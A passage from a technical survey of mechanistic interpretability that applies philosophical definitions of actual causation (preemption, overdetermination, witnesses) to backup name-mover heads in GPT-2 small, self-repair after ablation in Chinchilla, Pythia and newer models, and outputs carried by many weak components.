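| Heads | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

When the primary name movers are removed, the backups' contribution triples, but they supply slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest comes from heads that had been pushing against Mary overall and stop doing so. These include the negative name movers, which probably suppress a name less when earlier heads have written less of it (copy suppression). *Mechanistic Tomography* ranks the interaction between the primary and negative name movers first among those it measured.

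### A score for heads that do nothing yet

Wang and colleagues came across the backups by accident. Gong and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find them, so they compare each head's effect in two states of the model. Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model, $z_u$ the logits with head $u$ removed, $z_S$ the logits with the primary set $S$ removed, and $z_{S \cup u}$ the logits with both removed. The effect of removing $u$ is $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$ when the primaries are present and $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$ when they are gone. The score of $u$ is the growth in the size of this effect:

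$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities, and $\mathcal{E}$ is averaged over prompts. The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any shift common to all logits, which would not affect the softmax output. Gong and colleagues call the method conditional co-ablation.

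They also prove that some backups are invisible without the second state. Suppose $q$ is 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are gone. There are two more components, a backup $b$ and a bystander $n$, both with activation 1. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is a push towards the right answer, and $n$ does not appear at all. With $q = 1$ the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so removing $b$ changes nothing, and neither does changing it slightly. The same is true of $n$. The two therefore have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, and any score that uses only those three facts about each component must rate them equally. With $q = 0$, however, the bracket equals $b$, so removing $b$ loses the whole push $w$ while removing $n$ still does nothing.

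If we treat these values as on or off, this is the rock-throwing network. The primaries correspond to Suzy, $b$ to Billy, and $n$ to a bystander without a rock. Removing Billy or the bystander from the intact model doesn't distinguish them. Removing Suzy first does, but Billy is still not a cause, because his throw fails clause (b) of the 2005 definition. Conditional co-ablation tests only something like clause (a), so a high score shows that a component would have mattered with the primaries removed, but not whether it was a cause of the actual output.

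On GPT-2 small, the score separates the eight known backups from the other 133 non-primary heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which means that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablation gives 0.603, and ranking them only by their effect after the primaries are gone gives 0.758. Much of the gain therefore comes from the subtraction, which removes heads that matter in both states. Even so, the top eight heads include only four of the known backups, and the top twenty include about six.

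The paper's abstract and tables give different figures for two results. The strongest competing gradient-based method that uses only the intact model scores 0.815 in the abstract and 0.665 in the tables. The other result is incompleteness, the gap between how much removing the primary heads hurts the full model and how much it hurts the circuit alone. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to the circuit reduces this gap from 0.75 to 0.21 in the abstract and from 0.47 to 0.24 in the tables. The tables are probably more reliable, since they break the results down by sample of prompts. The 0.941 figure is the same in both.

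Several controls address the worry that the score simply finds heads that react to any damage.

- Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those that matched the primaries in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they shifted the output. Removing 16 such triples instead of the primaries gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance.
- Adding four unrelated heads to the true primaries lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.
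- All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a preference for late heads could inflate the result. Among late heads only, the AUC was still 0.909.
- Freezing the scale that each normalization step (LayerNorm) applies raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling does not create the signal.

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so their labels favor a score that also removes the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five backups without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to Mary and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. The score reached 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

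GPT-2 small does not quite reach the worst case that the proof describes. In the intact model, the correlation across prompts between the size of a head's output and the size of the primary heads' outputs recovered the original labels with an AUC of 0.93. So the backups can be recognizable without removing any heads, provided one compares heads with each other instead of scoring each one separately.

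The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a direct measurement of which heads perform the repair, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to specify the primary heads.

### Holding the backups at their actual values

Whether the primaries caused this output under the 2015 definition is a separate question from where the backups are. Gong and colleagues ran the experiment needed to answer it, although their aim was to measure repair. They removed the primaries and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to 1.72.

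Let's treat these averages as if they were the figures for our one prompt, and take the event to be "the margin is at least 2".

1. *Did the candidate and the event both occur?* The three primaries wrote what they wrote, and the margin was 2.57, so AC1 holds.
2. *Is there a witness?* Without one, zeroing the primaries leaves a margin of 2.29 and the event still happens. With the backups held at their actual outputs, the margin is 1.72 and the event does not happen. The backups' outputs therefore play the part of Billy's rock failing to hit the bottle, and AC2 holds.
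3. *Would a smaller set of heads do?* AC3 requires that it would not, and here the three primaries fail. They contribute 2.52 directly, so at least one of them contributes 0.84 or more. If we hold everything else fixed and zero that head, the margin is at most 1.73.

So at least one name mover is a cause of this event by itself. The three together are not a cause, because a cause cannot contain a smaller cause. The but-for test, applied to all three heads together, would have ruled them out as causes.

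"Mary outscores John" is a harder event to explain. If we zero all three primaries and hold everything else fixed, Mary still leads by about 0.05. To flip the answer, we also have to zero another head, such as the backup 10.6. It contributes 0.07 in the intact model, so zeroing it too puts John ahead by 0.02. On these figures, the cause would be a set of four heads that includes a backup. But the primaries' contribution varies by more than 0.05 between samples of prompts, so on an actual prompt zeroing the three primaries might well be enough. A different ablation, such as substituting outputs from a prompt where John is the right answer, could also change which heads count as the cause.

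Steps 2 and 3 differ from familiar measurements only in how much they hold fixed.

| Held at actual values | Name of the measurement | Margin without the primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Total effect | 2.29 |
| The eight backups | Path-specific effect | 1.72 |
| Everything else | Direct effect | 0.05 |

A path-specific effect is the effect that travels along some routes and not others. Holding the backups fixed closes every route that runs through them and leaves the rest open. Wang and colleagues' path patching is another case, since it closes every route through another attention head and leaves the MLPs open. In effect, they found the name movers by a but-for test with all the other heads as the witness. (Path patching can also close a single connection between two components, whereas a witness fixes a component for everything that reads from it.)

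Someone measuring an effect chooses in advance which variables to hold fixed, while testing for actual causation means checking whether at least one choice would make the event fail to occur. Urbaniak and colleagues make this manageable by having the analyst list which variables are suspects and which may serve as witnesses. In GPT-2 small, 23 heads in layers 10 and 11, not counting primary name movers, could respond to the removal of the name movers in layer 9. Any subset of these heads could be a witness, which gives about 8.4 million possible witnesses from heads alone.

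One could object that the frozen state is artificial. The backups would normally write more once the name movers are gone, so the network would never produce this state by itself. Halpern objected to the witness in the train example on similar grounds. The same objection applies to ablation in general, since zeroing three heads also puts the network in a state that no prompt produces. Freezing has the modest advantage that each frozen value is one the head had on this prompt.

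Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, deliberately apply the same idea to this circuit. They ablate each head by replacing its output with the one it produces on a prompt where a third name replaces the second "John". They hold components downstream of the ablated heads at their values on the original prompt and call these components witnesses, as the philosophical literature does. Since they do not know in advance which ones to hold fixed, they average over many sets of witnesses.

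| Group of heads | Effect without witnesses | Effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups appear to matter five times as much as the heads that contributed most to the output when no witnesses are used, but less than those heads when witnesses are included. The backups' score also falls a little with witnesses, which blocking repair alone would not explain. Pinning may also block the earlier backups' contribution through later heads.

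Mueller classes the backup name movers as a case of preemption, and says that in such cases ablating single components finds the primary cause and misses the backup. In the rock-throwing network, however, the but-for test misses both throws. His description fits only when the backup makes up for part of the loss. In Gong and colleagues' data it is roughly right but not very useful. Removing one primary head lowers the margin of 2.57 by 0.10 on average, and removing one backup lowers it by 0.05, so an analyst with a reasonable threshold would discard both. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, which compare whole groups, the reverse of his description holds. Mueller's claim that one can find preempted backups by removing the components already discovered and looking for new effects is better supported, since Wang and colleagues found these backups that way.

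### Backups that were already contributing

Unlike Billy's rock, which never touched the bottle, the backup heads have an effect on the intact prompt, contributing 0.57 of the 2.57 margin (22%). Removing the primary heads raises the backups' contribution by another 1.11. Under the 2015 definition, the 0.57 can be part of a cause, as head 10.6 was above, but the additional 1.11 cannot, because it does not occur on the intact prompt.

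Some of the eight backups are not preempted at all. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 9.0 and 9.7 run alongside 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, and they write the same thing whether or not those three primaries are present. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their effect after the knockout, rather than by how much that effect had grown. The four backups in layer 10 can be affected by the removal of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can be affected by the removal of all three.

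The heads that do react respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled the primaries' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These heads behave more like head B in the earlier three-component example than like a spare that switches on when the main part fails.

So the case mixes preemption with overdetermination. For a low threshold, such as "the margin is above 0", the primaries and backups together supply more than enough, and the smallest set that flips the answer may include heads from both groups. For "the margin is at least 2", a single name mover can be a cause, and the backups matter only as the witness. At a threshold of 2.1, the eight backups together also meet AC1 and AC2, since zeroing them with everything else held fixed leaves a margin of 2.01.

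Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He suspected that when several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each one can still be discovered by itself. In this circuit the direct contributions do add up, and the redundancy appears only when we ask a yes-or-no question about the total. Mueller had in mind a different kind, in which several components are active and any one of them would alone have produced the same downstream value.

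### A backup that did not act

The part of a backup head's output that appears only after the primary name movers are removed did not help to cause "Mary" on this prompt, so it does not belong in an explanation of what produced that answer. It does matter to someone who wants to stop the model from answering "Mary", or to predict what will happen if a head fails, because they need to know what would take over. A list of actual causes omits this, so someone relying on it could remove the name movers and wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

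Researchers tend to address both questions with a single circuit. Wang and colleagues require a circuit to be faithful, meaning that it performs about as well as the whole model when they knock out everything else. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's margin of 3.56, while the full circuit of 26 heads was off by 0.46. Reproducing the intact model's performance therefore does not justify including the backups.

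The backup heads are in the circuit because of two other criteria. A circuit is complete if removing any of its parts has the same effect on it as on the whole model, and it is minimal if every head in it makes a difference after some set of the others is removed. Minimality is again clause (a) of the 2005 definition without clause (b), so Billy's throw would satisfy it. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups, included largely because of what they do after an ablation.

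The completeness test also suggests that the account of three primaries and eight backups is incomplete. The circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled random ones, tried whole classes of heads, and searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time. Removing the random sets or whole classes revealed little difference between the circuit and the model. But the search found sets whose removal affected the two very differently, by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

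The difference between the same two questions probably explains a puzzling result. Pinning witnesses put the name movers back above their backups in the ranking. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used witnesses to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, pinning all the eligible ones made the circuits worse on all three of their measures. In Qwen3-1.7B it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. All three are measured by removing heads and letting everything else recompute, with nothing pinned. A method for finding the heads that produced the answer will do badly on such a test if scoring well depends on finding the heads that would have produced it in their absence.

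## Self-repair on ordinary text

Self-repair is a change in later components that offsets the effect of ablating an earlier one. The name-mover backups are one example, found in a small model on a few sentence templates. McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger model by ablating whole layers on factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on general text.

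### Ablating a layer of Chinchilla

The larger model was a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion parameters. McGrath and colleagues took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and cut off the end of each, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They tracked the logit of the model's top token minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

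For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes both what it writes towards the top token and anything that later layers use from it. To see why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect on the intact run, ablated one attention layer, and recorded them all again. Only layers after the ablated one can change, and the sum of the changes in their direct effects is the compensation.

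In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the top token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers called this the Hydra effect. On the intact run, the late MLP layers often lower the top token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

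When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When it was layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that erased less, and the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. On average, compensation was incomplete for every ablated layer past the thirteenth.

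### Single heads on a million tokens

A whole layer is a lot to remove at once, and factual recall is only one kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text used to train it. They did the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. As the replacement, they used the head's output on unrelated text. They define

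$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0. Its output on unrelated text usually contributes about nothing to this token, so $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is about −1.0. If the logit falls by 0.3, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7, so the rest of the network made up 70% of the loss. If the logit rises by 0.2, self-repair is 1.2, and the rest of the network more than made up the loss. If the logit falls by 1.4, self-repair is −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

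They looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model. The repair was partial on average but varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Some heads in Pythia-410M had considerable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating them. A head's average repair rate is therefore a poor guide to whether anything compensated for its ablation on a particular prompt.

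*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) appears to contradict this, since it found that direct effects and the effects of single-head ablations were closely correlated on its test sentences. But the correlation would be perfect even if the network compensated for 70% of the loss from ablating each head, in which case every ablation would understate the direct effect by 70%.

### Rescaling

Some self-repair needs no later component at all. The final normalization (LayerNorm, or a close relative called RMSNorm) divides the stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller too, and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except the normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

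$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

A small change in scale can matter because it applies to the whole logit. If the logit is 16, the head's direct effect is 1.0, and $S/S' = 1.02$, then the first term is 0.32 and the second is −1.02. The logit falls by 0.70 instead of 1.0, so the 2% change in scale restores 30% of the direct effect.

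In Pythia models, attention heads and the MLP run in parallel within a layer, so only the normalization comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. They examined one such head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The normalization scale shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% of the time when they used its average output, and always when they used zeros. Zeroing a head could raise the logit of a token that the head supported.

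The share of self-repair that comes from rescaling is less certain. Rushing and Nanda put it at about 30%, but describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. In the example with 70% repair, these would be 0.30 and 0.21 of a logit. The first version also depends on capping each token's share between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. They present the 30% figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, and warn against reading it as a precise measurement.

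### Neurons with less to erase

Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head shortly before the final MLP layer and, for each token, found the neuron whose direct effect rose most. This neuron had usually been suppressing the correct token, and it did so less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

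The neurons responsible for self-repair differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed a little after an ablation, but often in directions that cancelled, so a few strong erasers account for much of the layer's net response.

### The same numbers from three mechanisms

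A later head that takes over, a component that has less to erase, and a change of scale can each produce the figures in the worked example. Suppose the correct token's logit is 8 on the intact run, and the head we ablate has a direct effect of 1.0.

| What compensates | Logit on the intact run | Logit with the head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A later head takes over | 7 + 1 + 0 = 8 | 7 + 0 + 0.7 = 7.7 |
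| An eraser has less to erase | 7.7 + 1 − 0.7 = 8 | 7.7 + 0 − 0 = 7.7 |
| The scale shrinks | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 × 1.1 = 7.7 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3 in every row. If we also hold everything downstream at its actual value, including the scale, the logit is 7.0 in every row. For the event "the logit is at least 7.5", the head fails the but-for test in all three networks. It is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition in all three, with the later head, the eraser or the scale as the witness, even though the mechanisms are quite different.

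The first row is a case of preemption. The ablated head supplied the 1.0, and the later head wrote nothing but would have supplied 0.7 without that contribution. On this run the later head corresponds to Billy.

The third row has no backup cause like Billy. The scale is a variable that an analyst can hold fixed, but changing it multiplies all the logits by the same factor (apart from any constant bias added afterwards), so it can't change which token has the highest one. If Mary would fall behind John without the head, a smaller scale leaves her slightly further behind. Rescaling can therefore make the head look unimportant when the event being explained is the size of a logit or a margin, but it can't restore an answer that is lost without the head.

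In the eraser's row, the other components supply 7.7 with or without the head. The head adds 1.0 and the eraser subtracts 0.7, and removing the head removes both contributions. "Repair" is misleading here because no component takes over the head's job. The total effect of 0.3 correctly measures what the head adds after erasure, while the direct effect of 1.0 overstates it.

The definition gives a questionable result for erasers, because showing that the head caused the logit to reach 7.5 requires imagining the eraser subtracting 0.7 with nothing to erase. McGrath and colleagues give a toy version in which the eraser cancels its input completely. If the head adds 1 and we add other components that supply 8, the logit is 8 with or without the head. But removing the head while holding the eraser at −1 gives 7, so the head still counts as a cause of "at least 7.5", although the head and the eraser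 together had no effect on the logit.

Halpern's objection to abnormal witnesses applies equally to a silenced backup and to an eraser with nothing to erase, so it doesn't distinguish the rows. An analyst who reports a cause of this kind should therefore also report whether the witness wrote nothing on the intact run, as a backup does, or pushed in the opposite direction, as an eraser does.

### Why no component arrives first

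Philosophers distinguish early from late preemption. In early preemption, the first cause stops the backup process before it finishes. In late preemption, nothing interferes with the backup process, which fails only because the effect has already happened. Billy's rock is a case of late preemption, since Suzy's throw does nothing to slow it down.

A forward pass has no clear counterpart to this. Every component runs exactly once, in a fixed order, and the logits exist only after the last one has run, so no head is still running when the answer is settled. Running earlier doesn't give a head's output priority either, because heads in layer 3 and layer 11 both add their outputs at the final token to the same sum. If both write "Mary", and either would have been enough, the answer is overdetermined, however many layers separate them.

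A later head can be preempted only if something earlier changes what it computes. This is early preemption, and it is detectable because the later head's output depends on whether the earlier head is present. That output plays the role of the variable H in the rock-throwing model, so the analyst doesn't need to add a separate variable.

The closest thing to late preemption here is a backup head that stays inactive because Mary's name is already in the residual stream. If the event to explain is "Mary's name is in the stream after layer 9", that event itself prevents the backup from acting, just as the bottle's shattering prevents Billy's rock from shattering it. But if the event is "the top next token is Mary", the backup is prevented from acting before the event happens, so the preemption is early.

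Late preemption can return when the event spans several forward passes. Suppose a program stops generating text as soon as the model has given an answer, and we ask why the text contains the right name. A name in the tenth token then preempts one that would have come in the fiftieth, because generation stops before the model gets there.

### Backups or erasers in newer models

The most direct follow-up on newer models, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), supports the eraser explanation. It tested versions of Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried more than half of the verdict.

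Instead of ablating the core, they changed its activation by a controlled amount, the dose $\lambda$. A dose of +1 is the neuron's actual value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the actual one, setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, which does more than remove the neuron's signal because it goes far past the false statement's value. The dose also varies between prompts, which probably explains some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

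Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later components (single neurons or single output directions of a layer) contributed to the verdict at each dose. The contribution of a component that switches on when the core fails should stay flat and then rise, but 68 of the 81 followed a sloping straight line between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted two further doses fairly well. For 52 of the 68, the contribution rose as the core's signal fell. They conclude that these components are counterweights, which work against the core all the time, and that ablation only releases them. In the name-mover circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test follow the same rule.

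However, a straight line does not rule out preemption. If a core head writes $a = 3$ and a later head writes $2 - 2a/3$, the later head writes nothing on the intact run and 2 when the core head is removed. The later head is a perfect backup, yet its response is exactly linear. Backups and erasers differ in their contribution at dose +1, the intact run. Most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues list for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral opposed the verdict on that run, so they are erasers. In Llama, eight of the fourteen listed components had almost no effect on the intact run, which is closer to preemption, though their later effects were small.

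The amounts restored were also smaller than in Chinchilla. The counterweights restored about 6 to 11% of the margin lost at the core in the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models trained to follow instructions, and 11 to 27% in the versions without this training. Ahmad and colleagues included only components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so other components may have compensated as well.

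Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Removing a head shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its partner's may not. Many of the counterweights also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling cannot cause.

Erasure also happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers partly reversed the output of the layer before them, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. When they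 scaled one layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction grew or shrank nearly in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer in some cases restored part of it.

Patrawala and colleagues measured the direction of whole layer outputs, not their effect on any particular token. They also found no such correction in GPT-2, where self-repair does occur, so this mechanism cannot explain all self-repair. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does track a particular token, the correct answer, as Qwen2.5-3B counts the characters in a word. The model's last two layers lowered that answer's probability, the final MLP alone by about 8%.

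Evidence is mixed on whether networks compensate for the loss of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Rushing and Nanda remarked, without a systematic test, that the network did not seem to repair this loss. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the benefit that GPT-2 medium gets from repeated text, and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Ablating a much larger group of related heads in GPT-2 large removed all of it. Some of those heads may have compensated for the loss of the five, or they may have been doing the same work all along. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the heads' outputs before and after the ablation.

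### Why would a network repair itself?

Nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use, so the ability to cope with ablation seems to waste parameters. The oldest explanation is dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested for the name-mover backups. Small networks offer some support for it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout cut the number of features they represent by up to half, and suggested that each feature then takes up several neurons for redundancy. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and it still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that dropout isn't necessary, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2.

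McGrath and colleagues suggested "natural dropout" as a substitute. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that still works without that component will perform better. They call this a conjecture, and neither they nor the later studies described here tested it.

Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference account of self-repair. On this view, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and each layer reduces the error in it. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also removes the signal that would trigger the others. If that head is missing, the signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the network ordinarily works.

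Rushing and Nanda tested one consequence of the account by adding a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. Some heads then wrote less, in proportion to the amount added, as the account predicts. One head in GPT-2 medium did so clearly. But other heads wrote more, and some did a mixture of both. Rushing and Nanda also note that later layers could not easily replace heads that work only as parts of longer circuits. They present their evidence as preliminary, and the account probably fits some heads and not others.

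Patrawala and colleagues suggest a variant in which one layer produces several candidate features and the next, which can use more of the context, removes the wrong ones. They say they did not test this. They found that the corrections were missing early in training but appeared well before any instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found their counterweights in models without instruction tuning. So at least this part of self-repair comes from learning to predict text.

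Self-repair might also be partly an artefact of ablation, which puts a network in states that never occur in training. Rescaling is an example, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that there are others. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases of overdetermination, in which several components each carry a decision. Patching any one of them flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. This resembles self-repair, although nothing in the network compensates for the ablation.

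But some compensation is not just a reaction to damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. How much the rest of the network compensated depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

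## Outputs carried by many weak components

In self-repair, the but-for test fails because later components compensate for an ablation. It can also fail without such compensation, when an output depends on so many small contributions that removing any one of them would not change it.

Factual recall seems to be carried by many weak components. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces answers to questions about known subjects to several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up. No mechanism was enough by itself, but the sum was much more robust. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one component might raise the score of everything the model associates with the tower and another might raise the score of every city, so that only the score of "Paris" is raised by both.

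*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes number tokens that include "5", "005", "05" and "905". A rule this broad can't single out the right answer, so it takes many rules together to give the right answer the highest score.

Newer studies also find that single components matter little. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports experiments on copying repeated text at four model sizes and two stages of training. The smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed copying grew from one or two in the small or early models to three in the large or late ones. The size of this group reflects only the least redundant step of the circuit, so other steps may have more spare heads. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) presents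 a language model whose MLP layers compute explicit logical operations. Ablating one readable unit had a negligible effect on next-token predictions (less than 0.001 nats), but ablating a whole block did more damage than the units' separate effects would suggest.

### Ten heads against a lead of 2.2

Suppose ten attention heads in one layer each add 0.4 to Mary's margin over John, and the rest of the network gives John a lead of 2.2. Mary's margin is 10 × 0.4 − 2.2 = 1.8, so the answer is Mary. The heads run in parallel, so zeroing some doesn't change the outputs of the others, and we assume it doesn't change what later components contribute either. Zeroing $n$ heads then leaves a margin of 1.8 − 0.4$n$, which is 0.2 for four heads and −0.2 for five. The answer therefore changes to John when any five heads are zeroed, but not with fewer.

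- **But-for test.** Zeroing any one head leaves Mary ahead by 1.4, so no head is a cause.
- **2015 definition.** Holding some heads at their actual values doesn't help, because they would have kept those values anyway. Each set of five heads is a cause, since it flips the answer and no smaller part of it does. There are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ such sets, and each head belongs to 126 of them.
- **2005 definition.** Every head is a cause by itself. The contingency is that four other heads are off. If the candidate is then off too, John wins by 0.2. If it is on, Mary wins, whichever of the four others are off.
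- **Degree of responsibility.** Four other heads must change before the answer depends on the candidate, so each head has 1/(4+1) = 1/5, as in an 11–0 vote where each voter has 1/6.

The 252 causes all follow from the fact that the answer needed six of these ten heads, and any six were enough. An analyst can report that fact instead of the list without losing information.

The count also depends on the ablation. Suppose we replace each head's output with its output on a prompt where John is the right answer and the head adds 0.4 to John's side. Each replacement now lowers Mary's lead by 0.8, so replacing any three heads flips the answer, but replacing only two does not. The 2015 definition then gives 120 causes of three heads each, and each head's responsibility rises to 1/3.

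### Explaining the answer or the margin

The verdicts also shift with the event, even though the network and the ablation (zeroing) stay the same.

| Event | Heads to zero before it fails | Causes under the 2015 definition | Responsibility of each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The margin is at least 1.5 | 1 | 10 single heads | 1 |
| The margin is at least 1.1 | 2 | 45 pairs | 1/2 |
| The margin is at least 0.7 | 3 | 120 triples | 1/3 |
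| The margin is at least 0.3 | 4 | 210 sets of four | 1/4 |
| Mary outscores John | 5 | 252 sets of five | 1/5 |

If we instead explain the size of the margin, we don't have to choose among the heads. Each head has an effect of 0.4 on the margin, and the effect of removing any group is the sum of its members' effects, so this explanation involves no redundancy.

Because of this difference, Mueller doubted that anyone had found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He accepted that redundancy is common, since engineers can prune networks or train smaller copies of them with little loss in performance. But he had not seen a group of components that has the same effect whether all or only some of them are active.

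The ten heads meet his description if the effect is the answer, but not if it is the margin. Overdetermined answers must then be very common. Whenever contributions are additive and the margin is larger than the largest one, zeroing a single component can't change the answer, so no single component is a but-for cause of it.

Mueller's point that additive contributions can be found one at a time still holds here, because an analyst who measures margins will find all ten heads. But this works only if the contributions are large enough to notice. If a thousand neurons each added 0.004 instead, the total push towards Mary would still be 4, but an analyst who ignored effects below 0.01 would discard every neuron. Mueller rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable. Some behaviours may be spread over more components than others, and an analyst would then systematically miss those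 behaviours.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends ablating a direction in the residual stream instead of a unit, which removes a feature from all its carriers at once. If our ten heads all write along one direction, we can treat what they write there as a single variable with the value 4. Zeroing this variable puts John ahead by 2.2, so the variable passes the but-for test. This method does not distinguish one head from another, and it works only if the analyst can find a direction that the carriers share.

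### A weak cause beside a strong one

Real contributions are rarely equal, and the definitions disagree about whether a weak contributor is a cause when another is sufficient on its own. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which one dose of poison is enough to kill. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and he dies.

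Jane is not a cause under the NESS test, because any sufficient set that contains her half dose must also contain Julie's full dose, which is sufficient on its own. She is a cause under the 2005 definition, because Julie could have given only half a dose, and Jane's half would then have been needed. The smaller polluter of the river can likewise be a cause under that definition.

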